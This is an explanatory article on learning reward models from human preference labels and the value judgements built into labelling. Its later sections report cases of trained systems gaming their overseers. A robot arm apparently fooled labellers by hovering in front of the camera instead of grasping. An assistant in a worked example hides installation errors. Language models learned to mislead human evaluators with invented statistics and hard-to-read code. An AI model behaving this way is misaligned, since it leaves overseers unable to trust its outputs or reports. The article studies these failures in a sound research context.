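# Learning reward models from human preference labels, and the value judgements built into labelling

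## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's output, such as an answer to a question, a summary, or a second or two of a simulated robot's movement. The score is a single number, higher when people are likely to prefer that output to the alternatives. Developers then use these scores to train the system that generates the outputs, called the policy, so that it produces high-scoring ones more often. Researchers treat the policy as a probability distribution over everything it might output or do. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

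The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how anyone would write it. They instead showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which was better, and fitted a network to the answers. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers later applied the method to language models, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and said it had trained the model this way.

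The resulting score reflects how particular people answered a particular question about particular pairs of outputs, interpreted through an assumption about how people's answers depend on what they want. This is narrower than a measurement of quality, although the two are easy to confuse.

### Collecting the labels

Developers usually start with a language model that they have fine-tuned on example answers, so it can already answer questions passably. They give it a prompt and sample two answers, which normally differ because the model picks each word at random from a learned distribution. A person, the labeller, reads both answers and picks one, and the record of that pick is a preference label. Most later work followed the recipe for InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision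 in September 2026, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 example answers for the fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the final training of the policy.

Researchers ask for comparisons mostly because they take little effort relative to the information they convey. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, point out that qualities such as politeness, tone or creativity have no single correct answer that a person could demonstrate, while choosing between two candidates is often easy. Christiano and colleagues also found that, in some of their tasks, people could compare clips more easily than give them absolute scores.

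The 2017 experiments show how much the designers of a labelling scheme (the question, instructions, people, display and record-keeping that produce the labels) have to decide. The contractors read one or two sentences describing the task, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They typically took three to five seconds per pair. They could choose the left clip, choose the right clip, rate the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each side and left the "cannot compare" answers out of the database, so those answers had no influence on the score. This choice is defensible, but there are other ways to handle such answers.

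Labelling schemes for language models often collect more detail than a binary preference and then discard it. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes five-point scales running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which allows no tie because it has an even number of points. Anthropic's researchers, like others, still reduced the answer to a binary label before training, so "much better" and "very slightly better" received the same label.

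### From labels to scores

Getting from labels to scores requires a choice model, meaning an assumed rule by which a labeller's wants produce the label. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

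$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that A is preferred is one half when the two scores are equal, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other.

To fit the scores, developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen output and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on one label is

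$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. The loss is small when the network scores the chosen output well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one higher.

Suppose A and B are two answers to one prompt, and 75% of the labels favour A. Let $d$ be A's score minus B's. The average loss over these labels is $-0.75\log\sigma(d) - 0.25\log\sigma(-d)$. Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - 0.75$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability $\sigma(d)$ equals the observed share, 0.75. Solving for $d$ gives $d = \ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. The average loss is 0.56 at this gap, compared with 0.69 at a gap of zero and 0.63 at a gap of 2.

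The 75% could have come about in at least two ways. A single labeller might see the pair many times and waver, picking A three times out of four. Or four labellers might see it, three of them certain of A and the fourth just as certain of B. The loss depends only on how many labels went each way, so the fitted gap is 1.10 in both cases. But the wavering labeller would probably not mind much which answer came back, while the fourth labeller in the group would reliably get the wrong answer from a system that always gave A. Recording who gave each label, and asking the same people again, would distinguish the two cases, but the standard loss uses neither kind of information. Liu and colleagues point out that the formula treats all labellers as sharing one preference mechanism, which rules out the group of four in advance.

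The gap also doesn't measure how much a choice matters. If every labeller prefers A because B lacks a full stop, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best. In practice the gap stops growing for reasons unrelated to what labellers want, such as the common practice of going through the data only once. If labellers split 60 to 40 over how to break bad news to a frightened patient, the gap is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41, which is smaller than the gap for the missing full stop.

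The consistency of people's choices can reveal how much they value a difference if their judgements are noisy and the noise is about equally large in every comparison. Big differences in value then produce consistent choices, and small ones produce wavering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the formula in this sense when it says that larger gaps make a preference more reliable. But consistency also depends on how easy the difference is to see, and the full stop is very easy to see. Inferring importance from consistency therefore requires an assumption about noise that the labels alone don't justify.

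The labels also leave the absolute level of the scores undetermined, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no predicted probability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical literature, describes the scores as identifiable only up to an additive constant. For language models the ambiguity is somewhat worse, because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. So if a poem scores 4 and a tax answer scores 2, the labels give no basis for comparing the two scores. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the free constant by shifting their rewards to average zero, a convention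 that adds no knowledge about what people prefer.

A label records which answer the labeller chose, but not why. A labeller who picks a short, careful answer over a long, careless one may have chosen it because it was short or because it was careful. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses caution and concision as its example, and notes that the choice does not determine how much weight the person gave to each, or how the same person would compare two longer answers. A reward model's ability to learn these distinctions depends on which pairs people thought to include.

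### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers go back to the policy. They have it produce answers to a fresh set of prompts, score each answer, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left to run freely, this process tends to find outputs that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. The reward model is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal, and it has seen labels only on outputs of the kind that the starting policy produced. (Pushing the proxy up far enough can lower the thing it stood for, which researchers call over-optimisation.)

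The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Developers measure the move by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the outputs of the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes each output than the old one did. The objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

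averaged over prompts. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving: a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it go wherever the score leads.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each output its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is optimal, note that the objective for a single prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Training only approximates $\pi^*$, since it is infeasible to sum $Z(x)$ over every possible answer.

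The 75% corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln 3$, so under this solution training multiplies the odds of A against B by $\exp(\ln 3/\beta) = 3^{1/\beta}$. The table gives A's share among these two answers for two starting points.

| $\beta$ | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 243 | 99.6% | 96.4% |
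| 0.1 | 59,049 | 99.998% | 99.98% |

At $\beta = 1$, a policy that starts out giving both answers equally often reproduces the split in the labels. At $\beta = 0.1$, it almost never gives B, though a quarter of the labels favoured it. At moderate $\beta$ the starting policy matters a great deal, so an answer that three quarters of the labels favoured can still be the less common one after training if it was rare to begin with. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports a Bayesian reading of the same formula, in which the starting policy acts as a prior over responses and the reward as evidence. On that reading, the starting policy is a second source of opinion about what to output, alongside the labellers.

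Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the solution to express the reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the starting policy's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can train the policy on the preference labels without fitting a separate reward model.

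Developers cannot recover the missing constant, whichever method they use. Rawat gives a toy example of deciding whether to keep or replace an engine, with rewards of 1.0 and −0.5. The rewards recovered from the trained policy are 0.24 and −1.26. The gap between them is still 1.5, but both rewards are 0.76 lower than the originals.

### Where developers still use human labels

In 2022 the procedure above made up most of a language model's training after its initial training on text. It is now one of several stages. Lambert divides current practice into fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning (which covers RLHF and direct preference optimisation), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Verifiable rewards are the newest of these and have used a growing share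 of computing power since late 2024. Preference labels are still used for what a program cannot check, which Lambert characterises as largely style and the subtler things people like or dislike in an answer.

Published recipes combine human preferences with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. The last training stage of DeepSeek's R1, which made verifiable rewards famous, used automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models of general preferences for everything else. Several developers in 2026 train specialist models and then distil them into one, but recipes vary widely between laboratories.

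Language models now produce many of the preference labels, sometimes working from a list of stated principles, and Lambert says in his chapter on preference data that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Human labels are expensive (he treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one), and many newer teams skip them and use AI labels or somebody else's reward model. The developers of the most popular models still buy labels from professional workforces, and companies also collect choices from their users. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore can't examine most of the labelling decisions behind the systems they use.

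### Where value judgements enter

Some decisions in this pipeline are technical, meaning that a good enough experiment would settle them. Others are normative choices about what should count as better, which observing labellers cannot settle. For example, if 75% of labels favour A, collecting a million more labels would not settle whether that is a reason to give A to everybody. Normative choices arise in at least six places: the question that labellers answer, what they see, the choice model, who the labellers are, how their answers combine, and how hard developers optimise the result.

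The wording of the question given to labellers determines what "better" means. The same person might prefer one answer when asked "Which answer would you rather receive?" and the other when asked "Which answer is more accurate?", but the loss function treats both labels identically. Commercial labelling instructions are long documents that specify priorities and how to handle edge cases, so the people who write them make much of the judgement before labelling begins.

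Labels depend on which outputs are compared and how they are shown. A label ranks an output only against the alternative beside it, so the chosen answer may be wrong, just less wrong than the other, and whoever picks the pairs decides which contrasts come up. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* cites research on human-computer interaction showing that the visual display of options influences which one people prefer. Someone has to decide which display, how much information and how much time will elicit the judgement that should count.

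There is a decent technical case for the usual choice model, Bradley-Terry. The review of the model notes that it has the greatest entropy of any model with the same average scores, which roughly means that it assumes the least beyond them, and compares its role to that of the bell curve elsewhere in statistics. But a different assumption produces different scores from the same labels. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, on the grounds that people keep making some mistakes however obvious the comparison. Under that assumption, if 75% of labels favour one option, the implied score gap is $\ln 3.5$, about 1.25, where the plain formula gives 1.10. Experiments can estimate how often people contradict themselves, but deciding which of two contradictory answers was the mistake, or whether a labeller with unusual tastes is making one, requires some prior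 view of what the person should have chosen.

Labels from a few dozen contractors reflect those particular contractors, and who they were still matters after their labels are pooled. Rawat argues that pooling comparisons yields a single score that embodies some rule for weighing people against each other, whether or not anyone chose the rule deliberately, so the score is not a neutral "human preference". Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, he argues, because it drops the reward model but still pools the comparisons. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from statistics. They say that developers have to decide what to estimate before estimating it, and that the target could be an average over everyone, a score for a subgroup, a personal score for each user, or a robust aggregate. More data would only sharpen the estimate of whichever target the developers had already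 picked.

The last choice is how strongly to optimise the policy. Developers mostly tune $\beta$ for good engineering reasons, to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. But even if the reward model had no errors and reproduced the 75% split perfectly, somebody would still have to choose between the rows of the table above, and so decide whether the people who preferred B get it a quarter of the time or almost never.

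## A robot arm that only appeared to grasp: labels and what labellers can see

Labellers can only judge what a labelling scheme shows them. In the 2017 experiments, short video clips were enough on most tasks. Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a reward function, withheld that function from the policy, and used it to check how well training had gone. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human labels per task brought the policy close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. They also compared human labels with labels computed from the true reward. Human labels were typically between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task. On one task, a walking robot called Ant, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked labellers to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

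The seven Atari games used 5,500 labels each, and the results were less even. In Enduro, a racing game, a policy rarely discovers overtaking by trial and error. Labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting policy outperformed one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, the policy trained with human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

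The best-known result is the backflip, for which no reward function existed. The simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 labels and about 70 hours of simulated experience. DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), mentioned the backflip as something a non-expert's feedback could teach. According to the paper, though, its authors gave those labels themselves, so the evidence about non-experts comes from the other robot tasks and the games. Researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand and got a much less elegant flip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

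A clip shows nearly everything that makes a backflip good, but not everything that counted in the original robot tasks. Their standard reward functions penalise large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints), and Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching can't see torque. Removing it is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot forceful movement wears out joints and uses power, and the same labels wouldn't train the policy to avoid it.

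### The arm in front of the camera

In another task, a robot was supposed to grasp objects. It placed its hand between the camera and the object, and labellers mistook this for a grasp. The designers then added thick white lines to the scene so that labellers could estimate depth, which OpenAI said addressed this particular problem. The 2017 paper doesn't mention this task, and OpenAI described it only in a few sentences and an animation, with no label counts.

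Training can produce this behaviour without the policy planning to fool anyone. While trying out movements, the policy will sometimes put the hand between the camera and the object. If labellers prefer those clips, the reward model learns to score that position highly, and training makes it more common. Hovering there is presumably easier than gripping, so the policy tends to find it first.

Collecting more labels from the same camera would not have helped, since labellers would have kept making the same mistake. Leike and colleagues describe a different failure in Pong, which appeared when people stopped giving labels early in training. The policy reached situations that nobody had labelled, the reward model overestimated their value, and the policy learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of winning points. More labels would help in that case, because a person watching can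 see that nobody is scoring.

Two faults could produce the arm's behaviour. Labellers may have wanted a real grasp but been unable to see that there wasn't one. They would then withdraw the label if they saw the same moment from the side, and a second camera or some depth lines would fix the problem. Alternatively, the scheme may in effect have asked which clip looked more like grasping. The labels would then be correct, and a side view would give labellers no reason to change them. The designers would need to ask a different question, unless they only cared about looks, as a film studio animating a character might. The labels could be identical in both cases, so the labels alone can't show which fault occurred. OpenAI's account fits the first fault, since the designers wanted a grasp and fixed the problem by showing labellers more.

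The written instructions for the other 2017 tasks show how easily the first fault can turn into the second. They told contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen, and to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also made each label a judgement of only what the clip showed. Other instructions covered what labellers should assume when they couldn't see everything. In the Atari games, they were to treat a clip that might contain a frame of the player dying as definitely bad. In the pendulum task, they were to prefer a clip showing a pendulum that hadn't fallen to one where the pendulum was out of sight. Whoever wrote these rules had to decide how suspicious labellers should be of what they couldn't see, and that decision can change which behaviour the policy learns.

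### When labellers have to guess

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences mathematically. Let $s$ be everything that happened in an episode, $G(s)$ its true value to the labeller, and $O(s)$ what the labeller sees of it. The labeller has a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, which is the probability they give to $s'$ having happened when they see $o$. They value an episode at the average under that belief:

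$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Labellers then choose between episodes by the Bradley-Terry rule applied to these averages. (The model takes $G$ to be the sum of rewards over an episode, and whether people compare such sums is disputable.) Developers who overlook the difference between what happened and what the labeller saw will fit a reward model as usual. With unlimited labels, they recover $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. They then train for the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, whereas the labeller wants the one with the highest average $G$, written $J$.

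Let $\bar{E}^+$ be the average amount by which the labeller overrates a policy's episodes, counting zero for any episode they don't overrate, and let $\bar{E}^-$ be the corresponding average for underrating. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** $\bar{E}^+$ is higher and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher. The policy looks better, and the labeller overrates its results more.
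- **Overjustification:** $\bar{E}^-$ is lower and $J$ is lower. The labeller underrates the policy less, but its results are worse.

The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither overjustification nor deceptive inflation is defined in terms of intentions, so a policy can show deceptive inflation without representing anyone's beliefs.

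Lang and colleagues prove that, when each episode always produces the same observation, a policy that training wrongly prefers to the best one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$. The wrongly preferred policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best one, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher $\bar{E}^+$, a lower $\bar{E}^-$ or both. A higher $\bar{E}^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $\bar{E}^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

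In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The labeller sees only a log. Suppose the driver adds 1 to the value of the outcome, CUDA adds 10, a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the error message subtracts another 1. The log looks the same whether the assistant stopped after the driver or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. If a labeller who sees this log gives probability $q$ to a hidden failure, they value the outcome at $(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-5) = 1 - 6q$. The table compares three policies, all of which install the driver first.

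| What the assistant does next | True value, apparent value (CUDA succeeds 50% of the time, $q = 0.5$) | True value, apparent value (CUDA succeeds 10% of the time, $q = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0, −2.0 | 1.0, −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5, 3.5 | −2.5, −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3.0, 4.5 | −3.4, −2.9 |

In the first case, training picks the policy that hides errors, because it appears to the labeller to be worth 4.5. The labeller overrates it by 1.5 on average, so this is deceptive inflation. Training picks the policy that logs errors only if the labeller rates a silent log below a visible failure. If $q$ is the probability the labeller assigns to a silent log hiding a failure, this requires $1 - 6q < -4$, or $q$ above five sixths. A labeller who puts $q$ at 80% would still train the assistant to hide failures.

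Making the labeller more suspicious doesn't solve the problem in general. In the second case CUDA will probably fail, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But the labeller takes the lack of CUDA output as a sign of concealment, so training picks the policy that attempts the installation and logs the failure, which is an example of overjustification. That policy's true value is −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping.

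The results carry over to direct preference optimisation, because it learns from the same labels. We can also use them to describe the grasping arm. In images taken from the camera's position, labellers couldn't tell a grasp from a well-placed hover, and the depth lines then made the images differ.

### When modelling the labeller's view helps

If developers know the labeller's belief $B$, they can try to recover $G$ itself by looking for values whose averages under $B$ reproduce the labels. Lang and colleagues show that, leaving aside a constant, two valuations produce the same labels if their difference averages to zero under the labeller's belief for every possible observation. The difference must also be one that could arise from assigning a reward to each state. The remaining ambiguity is therefore $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, where $\mathbf{B}$ averages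 values under the labeller's belief and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ adds up the rewards in an episode. If this set contains only zero, the labels determine the valuation up to a constant.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. If the labeller thinks the two commands are equally likely, the labels determine only the average of the two commands' values, which is 11. Both true values are 11, but values of 1 for the ordinary command and 21 for the error-hiding one would fit the labels just as well, and a policy trained on them would hide errors. More labels based on the same logs wouldn't rule out these wrong values.

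The repair works in another example. The assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical package, with a command that prints nothing on success. The log is the same whether the assistant stopped after Python or installed NumPy quietly. But other, unambiguous logs determine the rewards of the steps involved in stopping, so developers can work out the value of stopping. Because they also know how likely the labeller thinks each case is, they can solve for the value of the quiet installation.

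Lang and colleagues tested the repair in four settings with a simulated labeller. Standard training chose a suboptimal policy in all four, while training that modelled the labeller's view found the best policy in three. One of those three was a CUDA setting where the theory predicts remaining ambiguity, and they attributed that success to luck. That leaves only two settings, both from the NumPy example, as grounds for optimism that the repair will generalise.

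$B$ is hard to know in practice, because beliefs differ between people and nobody holds a belief about the complete state of a computer. Where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the recovered values. Lang and colleagues suggest alternatives that avoid modelling beliefs, such as combining expensive labels based on a full view with cheaper ones based on a partial view, or letting labellers question the system about what they can't see.

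### Answers that are hard to check

A labeller can read a chatbot's whole answer but may not be able to tell whether it is correct, especially in only a few minutes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used two small language models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming. The first model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. They trained it against one of two reward models. One was specific to the task and was fitted to human judgements of such arguments. The other was general and was fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

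Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people checking programs had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem.

They then had 35 freelancers judge the answers and 10 students judge the programs, with 250 questions for each task. They did not tell either group which outputs came from the trained model. The freelancers had three minutes and access to the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

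| Change after training | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs judged correct | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. Random guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, so the freelancers in the first column ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't become less careful, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

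The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test that a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often when wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

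They also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than chance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets this kind of result as a probe failing to transfer between tasks, which leaves open whether the network contains an internal signal that the output is wrong.

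The main objection is that major bugs in the training set-up could account for a significant part of the findings. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued this in December 2025 in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. From the code, they found that the reward model for the question task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. It could therefore reward plausible arguments but had no proper way to reward correctness. The policy received such heavily shortened passages that it rarely had enough information to answer correctly. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

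This objection substantially weakens the case that ordinary RLHF has the effect in the table, because developers training a reward model to judge answers about a text would normally let it read the text. The evaluators still made the errors, which suggests that a policy trained against a judge that can't check facts may also mislead people who can partly check them. The missing passages don't affect the programming result, but the reward there came from a pair of easy tests, so that result is only indirect evidence about reward models learned from labels. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

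One response is to give people more information before they judge. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, which means collecting feedback after simulating an answer's consequences. But checking takes time and money. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that somebody has to check the sources to tell an answer that is really sourced from one that only looks sourced, and that preference labelling tends to skip this step because it is expensive.

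## A grid-world task: whether people compare outcomes or decisions

Even a labeller who can see everything in a clip has to decide what to compare. A clip is part of a longer episode, so the labeller could judge it by what happened in those few seconds, or by whether the robot acted sensibly given where it was and where it needed to go. These judgements can differ, and developers who are wrong about which one labellers made will misread even accurate labels.

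### Partial return and regret

In their 2017 clip experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare partial returns, meaning the sum of the rewards collected during each clip. Let $c$ be a clip with $T$ steps and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. The choice model is Bradley-Terry applied to the sums:

$$R(c) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t, \qquad P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\big(R(c_1) - R(c_2)\big)$$

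Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, which is how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward still obtainable from situation $s$. For a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$,

$$\text{regret}(c) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(c) + V^*(s_T)\big], \qquad P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(c_2) - \text{regret}(c_1)\big)$$

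The square bracket holds the best total still possible once the clip's moves have been made, so regret measures what those moves cost.

Suppose a robot is five steps from a goal and every step has a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it.

| Clip | Partial return | Best total from the start | Best total after these moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
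| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −2 − 3 = −5 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −2 − 7 = −9 | 4 |

The two clips have equal partial returns, so the partial-return model predicts that people choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that they choose the first clip with probability $\sigma(4)$, or about 98%. Most people would presumably pick the first clip.

The formula above works when each move has only one possible result. When chance affects the result, Knox and colleagues add up $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ over the steps, where $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total from taking action $a_t$ and behaving as well as possible afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket at bad odds then has positive regret even in a clip where the ticket wins, while partial return favours the winning clip. People can judge either way, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training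 or the labelling interface can influence how they judge. The regret model also assumes that labellers recognise good behaviour, which is less plausible where they have little expertise.

Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited labels generated by the regret model are enough to determine which policies are best, while unlimited labels generated by partial return sometimes aren't. One reason is the free constant in the scores. In the example, adding 2 to the reward for every step turns −1 into +1. The predicted labels for clips of equal length stay the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal and keep collecting points. The constant doesn't change which policy is best when every episode has the same length, and Christiano and colleagues fixed the length of their episodes.

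The difference also matters when labellers make no errors. Suppose a gamble wins $w$ or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative pays nothing. Someone who compares outcomes ranks winning above nothing and nothing above losing, whether $w$ is 9 or 11. Their labels are the same in both cases, so they don't show that the gamble is worth taking only when $w$ is 11. Someone who compares decisions prefers both the winning and losing clips to the safe clip when $w$ is 11, and prefers the safe clip to both when $w$ is 9. These proofs assume ideal labellers who follow one formula exactly, so they don't show which formula real people follow.

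### What people did on the delivery grid

Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery van on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Reaching the destination added 50 to the total reward and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either event ended the episode. Each move subtracted 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They described the rewards as dollars and had people drive the van before labelling. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". After removing people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

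Because the researchers had taught people the reward, they could test the choice models without also having to infer it. A formal impossibility result shows that an observer can't, in general, work out both what someone wants and how they choose from their choices alone. The researchers gave both models the true reward, fitted only a scaling factor, and measured the loss on held-out labels. The regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the partial return model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. When the difference in partial return was held constant, people also tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

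So regret describes these people better, but neither model predicts single labels well. A model that gave 57% probability to every answer people chose would get a loss of about 0.57. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because the researchers counted "same" as half a vote each way, and no model can get below 0.69 on such a label. The instructions may also have favoured regret somewhat, because they described the goal as maximising the van's financial outcome, which could encourage people to think about the whole trip.

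Knox and colleagues then used each model to learn rewards from the human labels, and computed the best policy for each learned reward. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 for random driving to 1 for the best driving. With about 180 labels or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's usually scored slightly higher. With roughly 20 to 90 labels, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

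With the first batch of labels, partial return produced policies worse than random driving. The researchers collected a second batch solely to improve its results, using pairs in which one clip reached the end of an episode early. Such pairs compare clips with different numbers of rewarded steps, so they provide information about the missing constant.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it is a little surprising that methods based on partial return have worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offered an explanation. Both choice models add up some number $g$ for each step of a clip and compare the totals:

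$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} g(c_{1,t}) - \sum_{t} g(c_{2,t})\Big)$$

Under partial return, $g$ is the reward. Under regret, $g$ is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The fitting procedure is the same in both cases, so developers who assume partial return when their labellers judge by regret learn an approximation of the optimal advantage and use it as if it were the reward.

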